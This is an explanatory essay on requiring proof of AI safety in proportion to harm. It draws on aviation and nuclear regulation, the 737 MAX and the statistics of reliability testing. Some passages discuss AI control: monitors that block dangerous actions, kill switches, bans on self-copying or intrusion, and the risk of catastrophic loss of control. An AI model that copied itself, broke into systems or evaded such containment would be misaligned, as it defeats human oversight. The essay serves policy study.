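# Requiring proof of safety in proportion to harm: the case for regulating AI that cannot be assured

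## The principle and the argument built on it

The worse the harm a product could do, the stronger the proof of safety governments require before anyone uses it. A company that makes toasters can test a few units against an electrical standard and put the model on sale. If some cause kitchen fires, the maker recalls the rest. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must first persuade a regulator, with years of analysis, that a large release of radiation is extremely unlikely, because a recall could not undo the contamination of a region.

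Since 2023 some AI researchers, and more recently some politicians, have applied this rule to artificial intelligence. They argue that advanced AI could do as much harm as a reactor accident or far more, that nobody yet knows how to prove such a system safe enough, and that governments should therefore keep it off the market, or prevent its construction, until somebody does. The argument depends on a few terms that people tend to use interchangeably in ordinary speech.

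### Risk, and confidence about risk

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. Engineers usually define risk as severity multiplied by frequency, so when severity is fixed, they can limit the risk only by limiting how often the harm occurs. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will cause a given harm no more often than a stated limit. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a limit of one failure in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to work.

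Assurance therefore concerns a claim about risk, and it can be missing even where the risk is low. The space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, illustrates the difference between risk and assurance. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's managers told the inquiry they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the figure at about 1 in 100. The shuttle's actual risk did not depend on either number. The managers lacked assurance because they had no good grounds for their reassuring figure. An AI system could be harmless in fact and still be unassurable, because no available method can give the confidence that its possible harm calls for.

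"Proof" here does not mean a mathematical theorem. Even people who want to halt the most advanced AI do not ask for one. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No", arguing that a theorem about an AI may not describe its actual behaviour if people are wrong about how the world works.

How much risk is too much is a separate question. Electropedia's entry *tolerable risk* (2013), part of the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines the term as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The word entered British regulation through a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield asked the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear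 power. According to the document HSE produced in response, he also held that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* summarises the scheme's three regions: unacceptable risks, broadly acceptable risks, and between them risks that are tolerable only once the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

The last term is the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence. Price, drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, explains why it may fall more heavily on one side. A criminal court puts it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm. An emergency room does the opposite, treating many healthy people as possible heart patients so that it misses as few real ones as it can. Who carries the burden matters most when little is known, because a product then stays off the market if developers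 must show that it is safe, but gets through if regulators must show that it is dangerous. Much of the debate over AI law has assumed that regulators carry the burden. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and several of the state's members of Congress opposed an AI bill because it addressed future risks that nobody had yet observed.

### The rule as a formula

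Let S be the severity of an accident, counted in deaths, and let T be the largest expected loss that society will tolerate, in deaths per year. If the accident has probability p in any year, the expected loss is p × S, and keeping it within T requires

p ≤ T / S.

If society tolerates an expected loss T of one death a year, an accident that would kill a million people can have an annual probability p of at most one in a million. This limit covers all copies of the product combined, so if a thousand plants carry the same danger, the limit for each is about one in a billion per year. If an AI model answers a billion requests a year and any one of them could cause the accident, the limit per request is about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. For an accident that would kill all eight billion people, the same T gives an annual limit of roughly one in eight billion.

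The inequality is only half of the rule, because somebody must also show that it holds, with a stated level of confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this second half is so demanding. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that matters is then

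P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of hiding a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term alone is then one in a million. The true estimate is a thousand times higher than the reported one, and a product relying on that report would just fail the limit in the example above. Ord and colleagues think one flaw in a thousand is optimistic, since a statistical model of retractions in the biomedical literature suggests a rate of one to ten per thousand papers, and retraction catches only some errors. At ten per thousand, the product misses the limit by a factor of ten.

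So the confidence required also rises with severity. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of meeting the one-in-a-million limit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If being wrong means a one-in-a-thousand chance of the accident, that doubt alone adds a risk fifty times the limit. A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt but not eliminate it. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a rough scale on which "weak" assurance supports failure rates around one in a thousand, "modest" one in a million, "strong" one in a billion (the level required for airliners) and "exceptional" one in a trillion, which they suggest for existential risks. They call these allocations speculative.

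T can vary with the kind of harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the best-known advocate of applying the rule to AI, urged governments at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence", NDTV reported. In an earlier newspaper interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he said that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the limit for human extinction should lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That multiple corresponds to a present risk of about one in a thousand per year, or 10 per cent over a century. Sundar Pichai of Google has estimated the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic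 at 25 per cent, but the multiple cannot be calculated from such estimates without a period of years. If the 10 per cent applied to a decade, the multiple would be ten times larger. Russell's limit is also eight to eighty times looser than the one in eight billion that strict proportion gives when T is one death a year.

### How the rule reached AI

The idea was circulating before Russell presented it to the US Senate. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". It drew on the older Asilomar AI Principles, which call for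 managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources".

Russell stated the rule as a regulatory requirement that July, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. Replying to commentators who had called AI impossible to regulate, he wrote that governments had regulated nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches with reasonable success, and that food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches face far more regulations than AI does. In all these areas, the provider must show that the product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. "If that's not possible," he wrote, "so be it." In December he told a Senate forum, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, that developers should have to show regulators rigorously that their systems are safe before releasing them.

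Russell also admitted in his testimony that nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk, or how to identify the earlier systems whose further development could lead to one. He proposed minimum requirements instead. A system that copies itself, breaks into other computers or defames real people should come off the market at once, and every provider should have a working means of shutting its system down. Meeting these requirements is necessary for safety but, he stressed, not sufficient. The difficulty remained in January 2026, when he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt, in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), that AI companies must prove their systems safe and beneficial, but that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

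By late 2026, the comparison with other industries had become part of ordinary political debate. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aeroplanes, with criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI asked for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before each frontier release.

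### The argument step by step

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. The more severe the harm a product could cause, the stronger the proof of safety must be before anyone uses it.
2. Some AI systems, existing or foreseeable, could cause extremely severe harm.
3. No method now available can give proof of the strength that such harm calls for.
4. Therefore nobody should deploy such systems (in stronger versions, build them) until a method can.
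5. Governments must enforce this, because developers will not hold back on their own.

Step 1 is a value judgement, because someone has to choose T and decide who should carry the burden of proof. Once T is chosen, the limit follows by arithmetic.

Whether AI could do such harm is an empirical question, but nobody can settle it by trial. The evidence so far is largely expert judgement. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Under the rule, a sceptic who calls catastrophe "unlikely" has to mean something like less than one in a million, and that claim needs assurance of its own. Price likewise argues that the bar for setting such concerns aside is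 exceedingly high. One objection is that the same reasoning would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that this objection has force in general, and relies on expert judgement to screen out idle fears. He denies that it applies to AI, where experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

Step 3 is also empirical, but how much proof is enough depends on the T chosen in step 1. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety" of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar view from conventional engineering. Testing alone cannot support claims of very low failure rates, and in their judgement it is currently infeasible to understand the inner workings of machine learning systems in enough detail to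 supplement the tests. The claim does not cover all AI. A developer can argue that a weak enough model is unable to cause a catastrophe, which is how *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests defending the systems of its day, but this argument becomes less convincing as models improve.

The conclusion in step 4 needs one more premise, that going without the technology for a time is better than running the risk. People tolerate risk in return for benefits, and the benefits here could be very large. Russell himself, in his testimony, values general-purpose AI at about 14 quadrillion dollars. Someone could accept the first three steps and still hold that benefits that large justify a higher T. Step 5, on enforcement, combines a factual claim about competition with a judgement about the proper use of state power. On competition, Fortune (2026) reported that Russell believes the heads of the main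 AI companies want to stop but cannot do so "unilaterally", because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them.

### Three versions of the demand

Russell's 2023 version is the mildest in legal terms. A company may build and study any system, but may not sell or publish it until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. Medicines reach the market in the same way. The rule leaves researchers free to use real systems to look for the missing methods for proving safety. It does not address harm that starts inside the laboratory, where someone might steal the model or the company's own use of it might go wrong.

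A rule of "no development without proof" closes that gap. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit AI development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer first offers affirmative evidence of safety, though it acknowledges that AI experts do not know how to provide such evidence. *Declare and Justify* (2024) would have developers list the assumptions behind their safety tests and would stop high-risk development unless those assumptions hold with very high probability. Under *Keep the Future Human* (2023), developers would need licences for development as well as deployment, and regulators would assume that even closed models will spread unless there is very high assurance of their security. Developers could not build systems judged intrinsically unsafe. The drawback of this version is that it is circular. Some of the best evidence about a system comes from examining it, but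 developers would have to provide evidence before the system exists, from smaller models or from the design.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) takes a more conditional position between the two. It asks governments to be ready to license development and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities "until adequate protections are ready".

A third version allows release, but only within limits that do not rely on the AI being safe. In the design Bloomfield and Rushby describe, simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional means monitor the AI and block or correct dangerous actions, with several layers in case one fails. The burden of proof then falls on these components and on the boundary around the system, and the AI itself may remain opaque. Part of Khanna's proposal is of this kind, since he would certify containment, including kill switches and a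 rule that a system must get human permission before rewriting itself. The approach suits an AI with a narrow task and a short list of actions to block. For a general-purpose system, it is much harder to specify those actions in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that recovering after a failure, the usual last resort, does not directly address harm that is existential or irreversible.

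## How aviation and nuclear power match proof to harm

People who want AI regulated in proportion to its possible harm usually point to aircraft and nuclear reactors. Regulators in both industries have expressed this principle in numbers, though in different ways, and both industries have had accidents that the calculations did not predict.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The designers of an airliner start with a list of its functions, such as braking, measuring airspeed and moving the tail surfaces. For each function, they work out how it could fail. It might stop working, start when it shouldn't, or give a false reading without warning. They then grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. The grade determines how often the failure is allowed to occur and how thoroughly the designers must check any software involved.

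| Grade | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people; crew close to overwhelmed | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Possible injuries; much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
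| Minor | Some discomfort; slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

For hardware, engineers show that a design meets the rate by working backwards from the failure to its causes. Suppose an aircraft loses a control surface only if two pumps fail in the same hour, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If no single event can disable both pumps, the two failures are independent and will coincide once in ten billion hours, so the design passes. But in 1989, fragments of a broken engine fan cut all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10, leaving the crew without normal flight controls. Designers must therefore search separately for shared causes of failure. Regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely.

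The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident records. Regulators explain in their guidance that airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They decided that new designs should do no worse, so they limited all system failures together to one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, an assumption they call arbitrary, and divided the limit equally among them, which allows each condition to occur once per billion flight hours.

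Aviation regulators took the existing accident rate as their tolerable risk and set the limit per flight hour, so the number of accidents it permits grows with traffic. A fleet flying 50 million hours a year could have five catastrophic system failures annually and still meet the limit. Airlines have done much better than that, but a per-hour limit would be a poor model for a harm that society could not survive even once.

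### Software, where nobody can measure the rate

Software does not wear out. It fails when certain inputs trigger a mistake that has been in the code from the start, so engineers cannot look up its failure rate as they would for a pump. They also cannot measure a rate as low as one in a billion by testing, and the next section gives the arithmetic. Regulators instead require more careful work when a failure could do more harm.

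Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. They must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and account for any code that no requirement explains. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the software deploys the brakes only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground, tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the brakes deploy. Someone other than the author must check 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, compared with 5 of 62 at level C.

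Nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives produces a failure rate of one in a billion. The belief that careful work makes failures rare rests on engineering judgement and a good service record. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assurance at this level needs near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Matching proof to harm depends on grading the harm correctly. In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines sat higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The original version of MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor signal, and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees.

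Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise it and correct it within seconds. According to the Indonesian investigators of the first crash, this grade meant Boeing did not have to carry out the detailed failure analyses required for a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" failure.

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The software could now act on a reading from a single sensor, which measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. It could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, repeatedly, for as long as the reading stayed high. Boeing did not raise the grade. That month it also asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

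Boeing employees authorised by the FAA to act on its behalf did much of the checking. In a company survey that year, 39 per cent of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification documents as MCAS changed, and that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess it independently.

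The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight repeatedly set off MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down, and the crash killed 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had reminded pilots how to respond, and let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months.

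Two crashes in well under two million flight hours is a rate more than a thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures. Yet the software did what its specification required. Bloomfield and Rushby list the MCAS crashes among "system failures", in which parts that each work as specified interact in ways nobody anticipated. This often happens because the designers defined the system too narrowly. Boeing had counted on the pilots as a safeguard without testing how they would react when one bad sensor also set off several other alarms.

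Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer was not enough to prevent this, because the manufacturer also chose the severity grade, supplied most of the checkers, and could change the design without anyone reassessing the grade. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that tightened the FAA's control over delegated staff and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. AI rules that let developers grade their own models would have the same weakness.

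### Nuclear power starts from the neighbours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said in its 1986 safety goals that, for an average person living within a mile of a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. It set the same percentage for cancer deaths within about ten miles, relative to cancer deaths from all other causes. If about 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first goal limits the risk of prompt death to about 1 in 2 million per year.

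Engineers cannot design a cooling system directly to meet a target death rate among people living near the plant, so the NRC uses intermediate targets. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a large early release of radiation no more than once in 100,000. The NRC uses these goals to judge whether its detailed rules on design and equipment are strict enough. An operator earns its licence by meeting those rules, not the goals themselves.

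Analysts estimate the frequencies by probabilistic risk assessment, which a team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen first applied to complete reactors in 1975. They list the events that could start an accident, then follow each one through the safety systems that might stop it. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years, both emergency generators fail in one of every thousand outages, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten. Multiplying the three gives core damage by this path once in 100,000 years. Analysts add up all the paths, estimate how often the containment would also fail, and model where the radiation would go.

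In 1978, a review group appointed by the NRC approved of Rasmussen's method but found that his team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the report's summary in January 1979.

The British duty to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" applies even when the risk is already below any numerical limit. In a 1949 case about a coal miner's death, the Court of Appeal interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires the employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

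Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that would kill 100 people. A modification that removed the danger for 40 years would save 0.04 expected deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £80,000. The operator still cannot refuse the modification merely because it costs £100,000. If gross disproportion begins at ten times the benefit, the operator has to spend up to £800,000. But the calculation needs a probability, and there is no agreed probability for the worst harms from AI.

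### Hazards missing from the models

Two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but this accident began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at a similar plant in Ohio. The crew there recognised the problem in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. After the accident, the industry set up an institute to share operating experience, and the NRC paid more attention to small faults and human error.

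In 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres struck the Fukushima plant, whose owner had prepared for about 6. The water disabled nearly all the emergency generators together, and three cores melted. Multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would have given a tiny probability that all would fail, valid only if no wave could reach them all. The owner's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of over 15 metres was possible, and management had asked for further study. Verma and Williams (2025) point out in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* that engineers had settled the height of the seawall, the position of the generators and the design of the containment before construction began, and that these choices made the accident worse decades later.

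The world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by the end of 2011. If Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima each count as one accident, severe core damage had occurred about once in 5,000 reactor-years, twice the rate in the NRC's goal. The comparison is rough because the reactors varied widely and most were outside the NRC's jurisdiction. Still, it fits the warning from Ord and colleagues that the calculation itself may contain hidden flaws.

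Regulators updated their models after Fukushima, but the NRC also took a step that did not depend on predicting whether the next hazard would be a flood, an earthquake or something nobody had thought of. In 2012 it ordered American plants to be ready to cool their reactors through an extreme event that knocks out normal and emergency power at every reactor on a site. Operators bought portable pumps and generators and stored them where one disaster was unlikely to destroy them all.

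### Machine learning in a graded regime

Machine learning does not fit aviation's methods for software. Developers train a neural network on examples, so they cannot trace its behaviour line by line to requirements. The coverage tests in DO-178C also reveal little, because a typical network performs the same sequence of arithmetic on every input.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an extension called "learning assurance". Under its March 2024 concept paper, developers define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that the training data represent them. They then have to show that the trained model performs well on data not used in training and remains robust in all foreseeable conditions.

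EASA acknowledged in the same paper that nobody yet has an accepted way to meet some of these objectives at the highest levels. It therefore said it would initially keep machine learning out of components at levels A and B. Because the methods for models that learn from unlabelled data are less mature, it limited those models to level D at most. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes assign a component a lower level if an independent component backs it up, but EASA did not allow this for machine learning.

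Here a regulator has put into practice the argument for restricting AI that cannot be assured. Aircraft makers may still use machine learning where a failure would be less serious, and can gain experience there.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes the agency as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". The proposal would also ban systems that continue to learn in service. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process, which would prevent changes from making a system more dangerous than its grade allows, as happened with MCAS. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, by September 2026 EASA had yet to respond to public comments or publish a second proposal applying the framework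 to particular fields of aviation.

EASA's draft new edition of its concept paper, released in June (EASA, 2026), extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human present. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) quotes the draft as placing artificial general intelligence (AI able to do almost any task) outside what regulators can currently certify. The post also reports that EASA would let applicants drop one assurance level if their AI demonstrably made flying safer overall, except where a failure would be catastrophic. This would bring benefits into an assessment that has traditionally counted only failures.

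The level of proof required depends on how an algorithm is used, not on the algorithm itself. In a paper for a conference of regulators in September, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool may need no approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but that it needs approval in proportion to the risk if people rely on the output without such a check. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) discusses placing conventionally built safety monitors around an AI system to limit its behaviour, and expects systems that adapt in operation to be hard to certify.

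Nuclear regulators have done less. Verma and Williams found that AI was increasingly used in reactor design and maintenance planning, and that researchers were working on reactors that would run with few or no operators, but that regulators had taken few concrete measures. They cite published attempts to write safety cases for AI in such industries, but these concerned hypothetical systems.

### How far the comparison holds for frontier AI

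An aircraft designer can list failures because the aircraft has a fixed set of functions. The developer of a frontier model cannot make such a list, because the same model may write software and advise a chemist, and the severity of a mistake depends on a use that the developer may never learn about. Regulators can still grade a frontier model in a particular job, as EASA would if an airline used one to draft maintenance reports, but they cannot take that grade as evidence about everything else the model might do.

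AI designs are also less settled than aircraft designs. Engineers refined the airliner over decades, and each new type inherits most of its parts and methods from earlier ones. Even so, the certification system missed a dangerous modification to a fifty-year-old design when it approved the 737 MAX. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a new model can have abilities the old one lacked, so accident data are thin. Aviation regulators could derive their one-in-a-billion target because they already knew how often aircraft crashed and why, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to set a target or check an estimate.

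The numerical safety targets in both industries leave out deliberate misuse. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target covers failures, not hijackings, and the NRC expressly left sabotage out of its 1986 goals. Attackers choose their moment and adapt to defences, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk they pose. Both industries handle this danger separately, aviation with passenger screening and locked cockpit doors and nuclear power with armed guards. The NRC specifies the kind of attacker a plant must be able to defeat and stages mock assaults to test the guards. This is a closer model for harms such as AI-assisted weapons-making than the failure rates people usually cite. AI developers already do something similar when they pay experts to try to break their safeguards.

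The comparison partly holds despite the lack of data, because the first reactors had no accident record either. In 1950, American officials relied on keeping reactors far from people. Their rule of thumb set the radius of the empty zone, in miles, at one-hundredth of the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, or about 17 miles for a large modern reactor. As companies sought to build closer to cities, regulators turned to strong containment buildings. Regulators limited the harm an accident could do because they could not yet show that accidents would be rare. How far this approach can work for AI depends on whether a capable model can be contained, and a model, unlike a reactor, is a file that a thief can copy.

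Verma and Williams attribute the safe operation of today's reactors partly to "extensive trial and error" across the industry. That should worry anyone who expects AI to follow the same path. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were terrible or very expensive, but regulators survived to learn from them, which might not be true of an AI accident.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, draws the parallel at a lower level of harm. He groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research because the worst case in each could kill at least thousands of people within months. For nuclear power, he relies on a 1975 estimate of 3,000 prompt deaths. Learning from incidents makes sense at that scale, and his proposal would speed it up. A developer would explain in advance why its model poses no unacceptable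 threat to national security, then report within 24 hours any event that weakened a claim in that argument. A near miss would then count as evidence against the argument before anyone was hurt, as the stuck valve in Ohio should have. The comparison does not help with extinction, for which there may be no informative near miss.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and is the broadest assessment of the nuclear comparison. Hatz accepts most of the usual objections. AI is general-purpose software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about its risks. But she argues that critics misjudge the analogy's purpose. Researchers also use it to find precise language for strategic problems, learn from failed policies, and open ambitious proposals to discussion, and none of these uses requires the two technologies to be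 closely alike. She also considers it useful in itself to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

Hatz describes the works on domestic safety regulation, the group closest to the rule examined here, as "quite optimistic". These works favour an external oversight body with technical expertise and monitoring throughout a system's life, and they usually recommend adapting nuclear or aviation practice instead of copying it. Some of that optimism may come from her selection, since she excluded works without explicit recommendations for AI. The review would therefore omit a study that examined the nuclear case and found nothing to recommend.

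Wasil and colleagues propose a requirement taken directly from nuclear regulation. AI developers would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds fixed in advance. A reactor operator can attempt this because its analysts can trace a meltdown to failures of pumps, valves and generators, and they know from experience how often those parts fail. An AI developer has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates from which to calculate the overall risk, so it has to rely much more heavily on testing the whole system.

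## Why testing alone cannot show that a failure is rare

A developer who tests a whole system can soon find out whether it fails once in a hundred uses. Rarer failures take more tests to measure, so finding out whether the system fails once in a billion uses can take impractically long. This is true of both flight software and AI models.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A tester who has seen n clean trials wants to know how large p could still be. By convention she rules out any p that would have given such a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value she must still allow for satisfies

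(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

After a thousand trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. The system may be far better than that, or even perfect, but the trials cannot show it. If the system fails once in the thousand trials, the bound rises to about 4.7 in 1,000.

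The formula applies to hours as well as trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Accepting much less confidence would still require an impossible amount of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby write that, without other information, n failure-free hours give only even odds of another n. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of testing, about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

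This argument about critical software goes back to two 1993 papers. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. The observer's probability that it will survive another t hours is t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t), which is one half when t equals t<sub>0</sub>. To be 95 per cent sure of one year without failure, the observer would first need to see nineteen such years. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

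### Fixing faults and adding spares

Developers improve a program by fixing the faults that testing reveals, but the faults that show up often are found first, and the rest take ever longer to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard for flight software, and finding the last one would take over 300,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

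A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time without trouble. A developer who retrains an AI model after a bad test result faces this problem with every new version.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testers also cannot establish independence when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once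 in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, so the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently and that the system is hundreds of times safer than it is.

### Starting from confidence in the design

Airliners fly with software that nobody has tested for 115,000 years, and their safety record is good. The explanation Bloomfield and Rushby favour is that so much testing is needed only "without other information". Engineers who have checked a design thoroughly already have reason to believe that it contains no dangerous faults, and software without such faults will not fail dangerously however long it runs.

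Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), express this as a formula. Let c be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and q the chance that it fails on each use if it does have one. The probability of surviving n uses is

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. An engineer who is 95 per cent confident that the design has no faults can be at least 95 per cent confident that the system will run for its whole lifetime without failing, however long that is.

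Regulators will also ask what happens in the other 5 per cent of cases. Testing helps answer this, but nobody knows q. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo deal with this by assuming the value of q that makes the prediction worst, a method known as conservative Bayesian inference. The worst value lies in the middle, because software with a very high q would have failed during the tests and software with a very low q will hardly ever fail in future.

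Suppose an engineer starts with c, the probability that the software is sound, at 50 per cent and then sees a year without failures. In the worst case, faulty software had a 41 per cent chance of running that year without failing. By Bayes' theorem, c rises from 50 to 71 per cent. If the software is faulty, it again has a 41 per cent chance of surviving the next year. The probability of a second year without failures is therefore 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.41, or about 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the observer with no prior opinion.

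Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), calculated how much prior confidence different predictions need:

| Future use, as a multiple of clean past use | Prior needed for 90% confidence of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

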